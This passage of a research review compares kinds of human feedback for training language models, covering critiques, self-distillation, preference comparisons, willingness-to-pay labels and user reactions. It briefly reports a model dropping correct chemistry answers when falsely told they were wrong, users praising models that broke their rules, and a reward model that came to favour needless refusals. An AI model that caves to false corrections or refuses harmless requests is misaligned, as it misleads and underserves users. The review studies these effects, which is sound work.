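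Combining the two losses worked far better than either alone on summaries, but on emails with partial edits it barely improved on the untrained model. Misra and colleagues also tried keeping all the trained models and gradually favouring whichever one's output the user edited least. This was never the best method, but it was always close to the best.

The simulated users edited consistently and for known reasons, but real users may not. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) studied 53,600 edits by real developers and trained models to predict them. Training helped least with edits that changed what the code does, which are often the most important corrections.

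### Does the content of a comment help?

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model learns more from a written comment than from simply being told "wrong". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a question, received a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and answered again. The goal was to improve the first answer, since users don't usually supply a critique.

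One of their methods trains the model to give its revised answer on the first try. They call this self-distillation, but unlike SDPO it trains on revised responses. The method weights each revision by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers are right and every revision is right, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. With GRPO's usual baseline, the average reward of the revisions, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the corrections.

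The other method trains the model to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The comment itself becomes text to imitate, so it provides a signal even when every attempt fails. These are the results for first answers, in per cent except for stories, which an AI judge scored out of ten:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GRPO with critiques between attempts | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
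|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Putting critiques in the conversation during GRPO barely improved the model's first answers, because the model learned to use critiques but not to answer well without them. The two new methods did much better on puzzles and stories, but their gains on mathematics were small.

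The researchers then replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. Training on revisions then worked less well on both the logic puzzles and mathematics, so the content of the critiques had helped. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, and a detailed critique can pass on the larger model's knowledge or even its solution. The experiment therefore shows that detailed comments from a much stronger model are useful, but leaves open whether comments from an ordinary user would be.

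### Self-distillation on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using error messages and failed tests as comments. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. Training it to imitate the teacher's successful answers gave 42.7%. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. This fits the idea that SDPO depends on how well the model understands feedback.

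The feedback in the teacher's prompt included text about errors and, when the model had solved the problem in another attempt, that solution. In a shorter run, the trained model reached 39.9% when the teacher had only the error messages, 42.6% with only the solutions, and 48.3% with both.

The gains seem to have been specific to the training problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, noticed that the original study had trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. They repeated the experiment with separate sets of problems. On problems absent from training, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

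| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the training problems by 23.1 points, so it had mostly taught the model to solve those particular problems. One likely reason is that the teacher often had a correct solution in its prompt. Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one scientific subject also lowered its average accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO slightly raised it.

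Adhinarta and colleagues also tested a related method, OPSD, in which the teacher has a reference solution to a mathematics problem. Qwen3-8B originally scored 19.3%. After training, it scored 33.1% when the teacher's prompt contained the right solution, 33.2% when it contained a solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it contained no solution. The student improved mainly because it learned to copy the teacher's lengthy reasoning before answering. Researchers therefore can't attribute a gain after self-distillation to the feedback without also testing what happens when they remove or replace it.

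Results with other feedback are also mixed. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from adding test results to the teacher's prompt. The success rate was 26.3% with them and 30.4% without. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) found that the teacher often did better than the student, but that training didn't reliably close the gap.

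*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation with self-distillation in 1,200 training runs, mostly with example answers as the teacher's extra information. Imitation usually taught the new task better, but most self-distillation settings preserved more of the model's general abilities relative to how much of the new task they taught.

### What a useful comment contains

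A comment helps most when it identifies the mistake and explains it. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, examined how a teacher model's predictions changed at known errors in a student model's solutions to logic and mathematics problems. When the prompt contained only a correct solution, the teacher's predictions changed little more at the errors than elsewhere. When the prompt contained a critique that quoted and explained each faulty sentence, the teacher's predictions shifted away from the student's mistakes and towards words such as "Wait" and "But".

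Without the explanation, the teacher still reacted in the right place, but its push away from the error fell by about three-quarters on the logic puzzles. Removing the quotation made its reaction less precise. The tenant's comment is fairly good by this standard, because it names the missing information and the note is short enough that it is obvious where that information belongs.

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on the same mathematics problems with different kinds of feedback. On a 30-problem test, it averaged 35.8% with step-by-step critiques from a larger model, 30.6% with reference solutions, and 19.7% with GRPO. The exact gaps are unreliable because the test was so small and the researchers reported each method's best result on it. They also found that a comment such as "This step is correct" could make the correct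 step less likely, because the teacher no longer had the step's wording to follow. The critic therefore had to repeat correct steps word for word.

Raw error messages often don't explain what caused the failure. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that self-distillation made the model worse when the teacher had only failure messages and no successful attempts to learn from. Asking the model to write down the cause of the failure and keep a record of such lessons reversed the decline.

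But writing a good critique is difficult too. Maniparambil and colleagues gave several models the correct solution and asked them to find the errors in wrong ones. GPT-5.2 located a known error in 57% to 67% of solutions, while Qwen3-1.7B, checking its own work, did so in only 18% to 21%. Weak models also have trouble using comments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, the task was just to remove certain words from a sentence, and only models with 175 billion parameters succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. Much smaller models can do this kind of revision today, but *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that even large recent models failed to use all of the good feedback they received, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

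Models can also follow bad comments too readily. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that its answers to chemistry questions were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. If a model like this is the teacher in self-distillation, a mistaken comment can train the student to stop giving the right answer, as a mistaken thumbs-down can, but it can also teach the student a specific error to give instead.

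## Do different kinds of feedback carry the same information?

A tenant who needs a note about the boiler can compare two drafts, edit one of them, or write a note from scratch. All three actions reflect the same wishes, but a developer can learn more from some than from others.

To compare them, one needs a common description of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one for robots that learn from people. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people are more likely to choose options with higher rewards:

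$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options and $c$ is the one the person chose. The function $\psi$ turns an option into the behaviour it stands for, so the edit "change 'Dear Sir' to 'Hi Anna'" becomes the whole edited note. The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always pick the best option. Applied to the landlord note, the scheme looks like this:

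| Feedback | Options | What a perfectly reliable choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: the tenant picks A over B | A and B | A is at least as good as B |
| Correction: the tenant edits A | Every edit the tenant could have made | The edited note is at least as good as any other edited version |
| Demonstration: the tenant writes a note | Every note the tenant could have written | The note is at least as good as all the others |
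| Binary label: the tenant approves of A | Thumbs-up, which stands for A, and thumbs-down, which stands for the note the tenant expected | A is at least as good as expected |

With two options and $\kappa = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With more options, one choice can carry more information. If all options are equally likely, a perfectly reliable choice between two carries one bit, while a choice among 1,000 carries about ten.

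The last row of the table reflects studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A user who gives a thumbs-up is then comparing the response with the one they expected, which nobody else can see, so someone who expects little may approve of a mediocre note. KTO also uses a reference point, but estimates it from the policy rather than from the user's expectations.

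### When the learner assumes the wrong options

To use the formula, a learner has to know the set of options and the value of $\kappa$, both of which are hard to find out. The formula contains only the product $\kappa r$, so a learner that sees only one kind of choice can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. This matters when a developer combines several kinds of feedback, each with its own $\kappa$. If the developer overestimates how carefully people edit, the edits will outweigh more reliable evidence.

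The learner knows which options a person chose between in a comparison, but has to guess them for corrections and demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse conclusions about the reward. Suppose the tenant changes the greeting but doesn't notice that the note gives the wrong date. A learner that assumes the tenant considered every possible edit will conclude that the tenant was happy with the date. Treating the edit as a comparison between the original and the edited note avoids this error, because both versions contain the same date, but the learner then gets less information from a careful edit.

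In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) tested how much harm it does when a learner is wrong about which options a person could choose from. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could across a grid with patches of lava, and a learner inferred the reward while assuming the wrong set of possible routes. This error often made no difference to the route the learner then chose. They also proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, the effects of assuming too many options and too few cancel on average, as long as the person would give the same demonstration either way.

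The learner did worst when it wrongly thought the best route was available to the person and also left out some routes that the person did have. A small error about the person's options could then lead it to conclude the opposite of what the person wanted. In one example, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and all of those available crossed lava. The learner assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and had rejected it.

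### Two prompts of unequal importance

Comparisons avoid the problem of hidden options, but they leave out how much better the chosen response is. Economists call information about order alone *ordinal*, and information that also includes the size of differences *cardinal*. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the best model, however many comparisons it has.

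Their proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one asks for the dose of a medicine and the other for the note to the landlord. Model M gives the right dose but a clumsy note, and model N gives the wrong dose but a polished note. A developer running a health service and another running a letter-writing service, whose users almost never ask about medicine, might value the responses like this:

| Response | Value to the health service | Value to the letter-writing service |
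|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 50 | 1 |
| Wrong dose | −50 | −1 |
| Polished note | 1 | 50 |
| Clumsy note | −1 | −50 |

M is worth 49 to the health service and N is worth −49, so the health service should choose M. For the letter-writing service, the values are reversed. But both developers prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the polished note to the clumsy one, so they would give identical answers to every comparison. An algorithm that receives only those answers must give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

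Binary labels don't solve this. If both developers approve of any response with a value above zero, they will both approve of the right dose and the polished note and reject the other two. Unlike comparisons within a prompt, binary labels can show that a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. If a person applies the same standard everywhere, any response they approve of is better than any they reject. But a label shows only which side of the threshold a response falls on, so a wrong dose worth −50 gets the same thumbs-down as one worth −1.

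Multiplying the values of all responses to one prompt by 10 leaves their order unchanged, but it can change which model is best, because that prompt then matters more relative to others. The order alone can therefore leave out information needed to identify the best model. The constant that cancels in DPO is different because it doesn't affect which model is best.

The theorem applies only when a developer has to make trade-offs. If some available model gives both the right dose and the polished note, comparisons are enough to identify it as the best. To check whether training involves trade-offs in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

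The theorem is also compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, which can infer the size of the difference from the percentage of people who choose each response, but only if people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the percentages would be almost the same although the stakes are very different. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so a reward model has to estimate the percentage from similar examples.

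### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured how strongly labellers preferred one response to another by asking for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset, and released them as CardinalPrefs. The labellers reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a response, although the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

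The researchers then trained models with a method they call CDPO. Its loss has the same form as REBEL's, but its target is an amount a person named instead of the difference between two reward model scores.

The best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for people to judge whole models. Labellers compared the responses to each prompt, named amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, CDPO favoured the model the labeller preferred 90.3% of the time, and DPO did so 83.3% of the time. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where CDPO matched the labeller's choice 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Comparisons alone were enough in most cases, but amounts helped when the methods disagreed.

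In a second experiment, a reward model supplied exact differences for CDPO and only their signs for DPO. The CDPO model earned 50% more reward on average, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model did after 14,000. This shows what cardinal feedback can add when it contains no errors and the models are judged by the same kind of score. The result conflicts with the larger QRPO study described earlier, which tuned each method much more thoroughly and in which exact score differences gave REBEL no real advantage over DPO on chat.

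The third experiment used the human amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first four rows below show the percentage of pairs that the model's implied rewards ranked in the same order as the labeller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified whether the responses in each pair differed mainly in substance or in style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| All pairs, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
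| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO did better where labellers cared most and worse on style. But both models were close to chance overall and below it on matters of substance. The paper describes the Arena-Hard result as winning almost 55% more battles, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. The results depended heavily on $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO ordered 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both ordered 34% correctly. This experiment is weak evidence that people's stated amounts make a chatbot better.

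### Do the amounts mean what they seem to?

The method assumes that an improvement worth \$5 is exactly five times as valuable as one worth \$1. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that this is only roughly true, since \$5 counts only about four times as much as \$1 on the curve they fitted to the median student. Dollar amounts would then exaggerate the importance of the most important improvements, but they would still rank the improvements correctly, which separate comparisons can't do.

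A dollar also means more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much the labellers cared or how important their prompts were. It would scale up the amounts from labellers who saw mostly trivial improvements to match those from labellers who saw serious errors.

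Nobody actually paid, but the researchers cite work in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real payments. The correction removes exaggeration if people exaggerate everything by the same factor, but not if the exaggeration varies with the subject, for instance if people claim to value accuracy highly because that seems like the responsible answer.

It is also unclear whose benefit the amounts measure. The theorem concerns the developer's preferences, but the amounts came from five hired labellers reading other people's conversations. A labeller who doesn't need the medicine may not know what a correct dose is worth to someone who does. Only one person labelled each training example, and when several labelled the same small set, they agreed about 67% of the time.

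The researchers also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because their distribution has a sharper peak than the model's logistic curve. This argument is weak because the curve describes how much judgements of one pair vary, whereas the distribution of amounts across thousands of pairs depends mainly on which pairs the researchers chose.

### What comparisons can rule out

Comparisons can also reveal more than other kinds of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines which rewards remain consistent with each kind of feedback when the person giving it makes no mistakes. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the distance to a goal and contact with lava, so the learner only has to find the weights.

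With an unlimited amount of feedback, comparisons narrowed the set of possible rewards further than corrections, demonstrations or emergency stops did. Corrections and demonstrations only show that one route is better than others from the same starting point, and a stop compares a route with its own continuation. Comparisons can involve any two routes, including ones with different starting points.

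With only five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because each one implies that the chosen route is better than many alternatives. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their simulations. When the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for settling the details.

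The theoretical advantage of comparisons mostly disappears in the datasets used to align language models. A prompt is the closest equivalent of a starting point, and DPO can't use comparisons between responses to different prompts, such as comparing a correct answer about medicine with a polished note to a landlord.

This is also why the result doesn't contradict Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. In Larian and colleagues' simulations, the same few weights determine the reward everywhere, so a choice between a short route through lava and a long, safe one reveals a trade-off that applies to every route. Whitfill and Slocum, by contrast, allow each prompt's importance to be unrelated to any other's.

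Larian and colleagues also found that the choice of situation can matter more than the kind of feedback. They built 50 grids with the same reward but different layouts, and held back ten for testing. When an algorithm chose informative grids and questions, the learner performed almost perfectly on the test grids with every kind of feedback. It did noticeably worse with the same amount of feedback from random questions. Random comparisons were particularly uninformative in the lava grids because the two routes being compared rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

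### What anonymous choices hide

When many people judge the same pair, comparisons also don't show why they disagree. Suppose half of a group picks a formal note to the landlord and half picks a friendly one. Half the group may always prefer formal notes and half always prefer friendly ones, or everyone may waver between the two. Everyone may also think the notes are equally good and have picked one only because the form required an answer.

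Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish between lasting differences among people, noisy answers and equivalent options, however many people answer. A developer should personalise the model in the first case, average the answers in the second, and ask a different question in the third. But KTO tends to side with the majority and DPO compromises between the two sides, whatever the cause of the split.

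Two changes to data collection would help. One is to ask some people the same question twice:

| Cause of the 50–50 split | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | People who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences in taste | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The notes are equally good | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The gap between the first two columns of percentages measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. The other change is to let people abstain, which separates wavering from indifference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data that matched their assumptions. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a whim look like a lasting preference.

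When people disagree, combining their votes also hides how strongly each side feels. Suppose 80% of people slightly prefer A, valuing it 0.5 more than B, and 20% strongly prefer B, valuing it 3 more than A. On average, people favour B by 0.2. But if each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with these differences doubled, A receives about 59% of the votes.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the time people take to answer. It relies on a standard model in psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount. Strong preferences lead to quick decisions, so the minority in this example would tend to answer faster. The paper proves that choices and response times together reveal a group's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and answers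 only once.

Their method avoided an error that remained when they used choices alone, both in synthetic data and in a study of choices between payments at different times. They haven't tested it on language models, whose developers don't usually record response times. Chatbot responses also take time to read, so a slow answer may indicate a long response rather than a weak preference. The researchers discuss how to allow for time people don't spend deciding, but their main results also assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering.

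### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

If ratings and comparisons both reflect a single hidden reward, they should usually agree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*, using responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Annotators rated responses from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, so a response rated 5 counted as better than one rated 4.

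People's ratings and choices disagreed in 59.4% of 500 comparisons. GPT-3.5's disagreed in 58% of the 42,000 pairs it judged. Unrelated ratings and choices would still agree about a third of the time if each possible result were equally common, so the human agreement rate of 40.6% is low.

However, most of these differences involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. People's ratings favored one response while their choices favored the other in only 14.2% of cases. Ties were common partly because annotators used a small part of the scale, with about 80% of responses scoring above 4. Someone who sees two responses together may prefer one even if both score 6.

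People also disagree when they all use the same format. In a separate check, one annotator's choices matched the combined choices of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a pair as half a match when only one side called it equal. Scored the same way, ratings and choices matched about 63% of the time. Switching from ratings to comparisons may therefore have added little to the existing disagreement between people.

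The feedback format seemed to affect which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each new prompt, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked one. Human judges either compared the picked responses with those from an older OpenAI model or rated them individually. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

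| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By rating each response | +5.0 | +4.3 |
| By comparing responses | +5.3 | +11.2 |

Training on comparisons had a clear advantage when people judged by comparing, but there was practically no difference when they judged by rating. Many of the results described earlier come from benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which also use comparisons and so may favour models trained on pairs over models trained on scores or binary labels. The evidence comes from one weak model and one way of using the reward models, so the size of any such bias today is unknown.

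### Six kinds of feedback in simulated tasks

A simulation can remove human inconsistency by generating every kind of feedback from the same true reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) did this for ten control tasks, such as walking and merging into traffic. They trained separate reward models on ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions, as if someone had said "driving this close to other cars is bad".

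Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. The two kinds of description generally gave the best results, while demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Adding errors to the feedback reduced accuracy only a little for reward models trained on descriptions, but more for those trained on ratings and comparisons. Moderate errors in corrections sometimes improved the final behaviour, perhaps because they stopped the reward model from relying too much on tiny differences.

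These results don't show that people should give descriptions instead of comparisons. The experiments involved no people or language models. Each method received about 10,000 items of feedback, regardless of how long a person would take to provide them. The simulated descriptions contained exact average rewards, which nobody could supply, and the demonstrations came from agents that had already learned the task.

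In the experiment, reward models that closely matched the true reward didn't reliably produce better agents. A simulated humanoid learned to move almost as well as an expert from a reward model that matched the true reward poorly, while a four-legged robot did badly with one that matched it well. A reward model can be wrong about many situations and still guide an agent well if it is right about the choices the agent faces.

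### Combining ratings and comparisons

In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the learner combines different kinds of feedback by calculating how probable each piece would be under a possible reward and multiplying the probabilities. This assumes that the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed and that the learner knows how reliable each kind is. A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give can also be evidence. For example, a tenant who rejects a note without editing it may think the note is beyond repair, or may just be in a hurry.

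Metz and colleagues tried a cruder combination, averaging the predictions of their six reward models. In one running task, this worked as well as the best single kind of feedback. In a walking task, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes did worse. Giving more weight to the reward models that were more certain didn't reliably solve the problem.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) puts ratings and comparisons into one model by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. If $\theta_a$ is the quality of item $a$ and $\theta_0$ that of the imaginary item, a comparison of $a$ and $b$ depends on $\theta_a - \theta_b$, and a rating of $a$ depends on $\theta_a - \theta_0$. The model learns $\theta_0$ from the data, so nobody has to set the threshold for a good rating. Jeon and colleagues similarly treat a thumbs-up as a comparison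 with what the person expected.

In synthetic tests with 100 items, mixing ratings and comparisons did not help when they cost the same and every item mattered equally. Comparisons alone did slightly better. The mixture helped when ratings were cheaper and the main goal was to score the best items correctly. In that approach, ratings were used first to find promising items, and most of the remaining budget went to comparing those items. In the most favourable case, a correlation that gave extra weight to the best items rose from about 0.6 with either kind alone to more than 0.9 with both. Spending 10% of the budget on the less common kind was enough for nearly all of this gain.

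A similar strategy could suit language models, because a policy that already writes decent responses improves mainly by learning which of them are best, and ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale. But part of the gain may come from choosing pairs well rather than mixing formats, since the comparison-only model had no first round to guide the selection of pairs. The largest gain also required a budget equal to 1,000 ratings per item, whereas a response in a preference dataset usually gets one or a few judgements.

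## Do the reactions of ordinary users improve a model?

The main practical argument for learning from single labels is that users already supply them for free. Some products have improved by training on users' reactions, but these reactions are scarcer and harder to interpret than the argument implies.

### How often users react

Few people press feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. They sent it about 36,000 messages over nine weeks but gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 turns, or 0.6%.

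The researchers then had a language model judge the sentiment of every message that followed a response. About a third of conversations had no such message because the developer wrote only once. Of all the developers' messages, about 75% were neutral, 7% negative and 1% positive, so this method produced a signal on 8% of turns, 13 times as many as the buttons did. The model's labels matched those of two human readers 75% of the time.

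In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to GPT models. A language model classed 82% of the messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found far more feedback in the same source, counting the user's second message as feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. Its definition is broader, because it includes rephrasing a request or asking for something missing, such as an axis label on a chart. Someone who asks for the label may be dissatisfied with the chart, or may only just have thought of adding one. The amount of feedback found therefore depends partly on what a developer decides to count.

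Praise is rare under either definition. Users have more reason to write again when they are dissatisfied, so a developer who relies on follow-up messages has to learn mostly from complaints.

### How WildReward grades a reaction

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example of a reaction that is easy to interpret. A user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model replies with a whole sentence, and the user writes, "I said YES or NO only." To use such messages, a developer has to find them, grade them, discard the misleading ones, and train a reward model or the policy on the rest.

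Peng and colleagues did all of this with WildChat to build a reward model called WildReward. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted follow-up messages into five levels. With invented replies to the note about the boiler, the levels look like this:

| Level | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is useless" | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for under 50 words" | 2 |
| Neutral or ambiguous | "Now plan my holiday" | Discarded |
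| Positive engagement | "Could you adapt it for the letting agent?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thank you" | 4 |

The classifier labeled a message neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level. This left few positive messages, so the researchers relabeled a neutral message as positive if the same user had reacted positively to a response on a similar subject within two turns of it. This added about 12,000 positive examples. They checked the rule on only 20 cases, and it held in 90% of them.

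They also looked for complaints about correct refusals. Someone who asks for help with something dangerous may be annoyed when the model declines, and a reward model trained on that annoyance learns that refusing is bad. The researchers corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the final dataset of 186,000, and the effect was large. On test cases where refusing was right, the 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. The correction helped on balance, but it also made the reward model favour some needless refusals. On harmless requests, its accuracy in preferring the helpful answer was 72.0% with the correction and 97.0% without it.

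WildReward learns from the scores without any pairs. For each threshold $k$ from 1 to 3, it estimates the probability that the user's score $s$ is above $k$, and the reward is

$$R(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(s > k \mid x,y)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is the model's predicted average score. Training uses only the order of the levels, but in the final reward, each step between them is the same size.

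The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. The best of eight reward models trained mainly on preference pairs scored 62.8%. On another benchmark, RewardBench, it scored lower than seven of the eight. Its base model, Qwen3, is newer than theirs, so the feedback may not explain all of its success. A better-controlled test kept the number of examples the same and varied the number of users they came from. Reward models learned more when the examples came from ten times as many users.

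Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and DPO trained it on the best and worst, so the users' single reactions were converted into pairs. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when ArmoRM, an older reward model, chose the pairs. The average reached only 58.6% when the researchers made the pairs in advance from four responses by the original model. User reactions helped here because a reward model trained on them could score new responses.

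### Training on reactions without a reward model

Liu and colleagues took a more direct approach, using GPT-4o-mini to find praise and complaints in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with KTO, treating praised responses as good and criticised ones as bad. This is much closer to the use KTO's creators had in mind than the original KTO experiments were.

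They also tried using complaints to choose what to teach. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to prompts that had led to complaints, either from scratch or after reading the complaint, and the smaller models imitated them. As a control, the smaller models imitated its answers to randomly chosen prompts. These are the results with WildChat data, where higher is better and WildBench scores can be negative:

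| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, criticised prompts | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

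KTO improved Mistral, which started out very weak, but hardly changed Vicuna, except that with LMSYS data it lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. Training the models to imitate a stronger model's answers to random prompts, which required no feedback, beat KTO in every comparison.

Training on the content of the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more detailed. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on answers that take a later complaint into account teaches a model to guess at what users want but haven't said, which is harmful when the request already states everything.

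Poor detection of feedback may explain some of KTO's weak results. In conversations that people had labelled message by message, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. Praise was also a doubtful sign of a good response. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in the LMSYS data many of them came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it did.

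### DRIFT turns complaints into pairs

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses users' complaints and none of their praise. Its data come from WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from WildChat in which 12% of conversations contain dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In each training pair, the rejected response is one that a user complained about. The policy writes the chosen response after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the improved policy writes new chosen responses for the next round.

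The researchers compared DRIFT with two other methods. SPIN pairs a response that satisfied a user, as the chosen one, with the policy's own response, as the rejected one. In iterative DPO, the policy writes both responses, one after seeing the user's complaint and one before. All three methods started from a model trained on 491 pairs in which a user had disliked one response and liked its revision. The table gives results for two Qwen2.5 models after two rounds of training on about 4,000 examples. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length.

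| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| The 491 starting pairs | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 56.6 | 40.1 | 47.3 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 | 41.5 | 43.5 |

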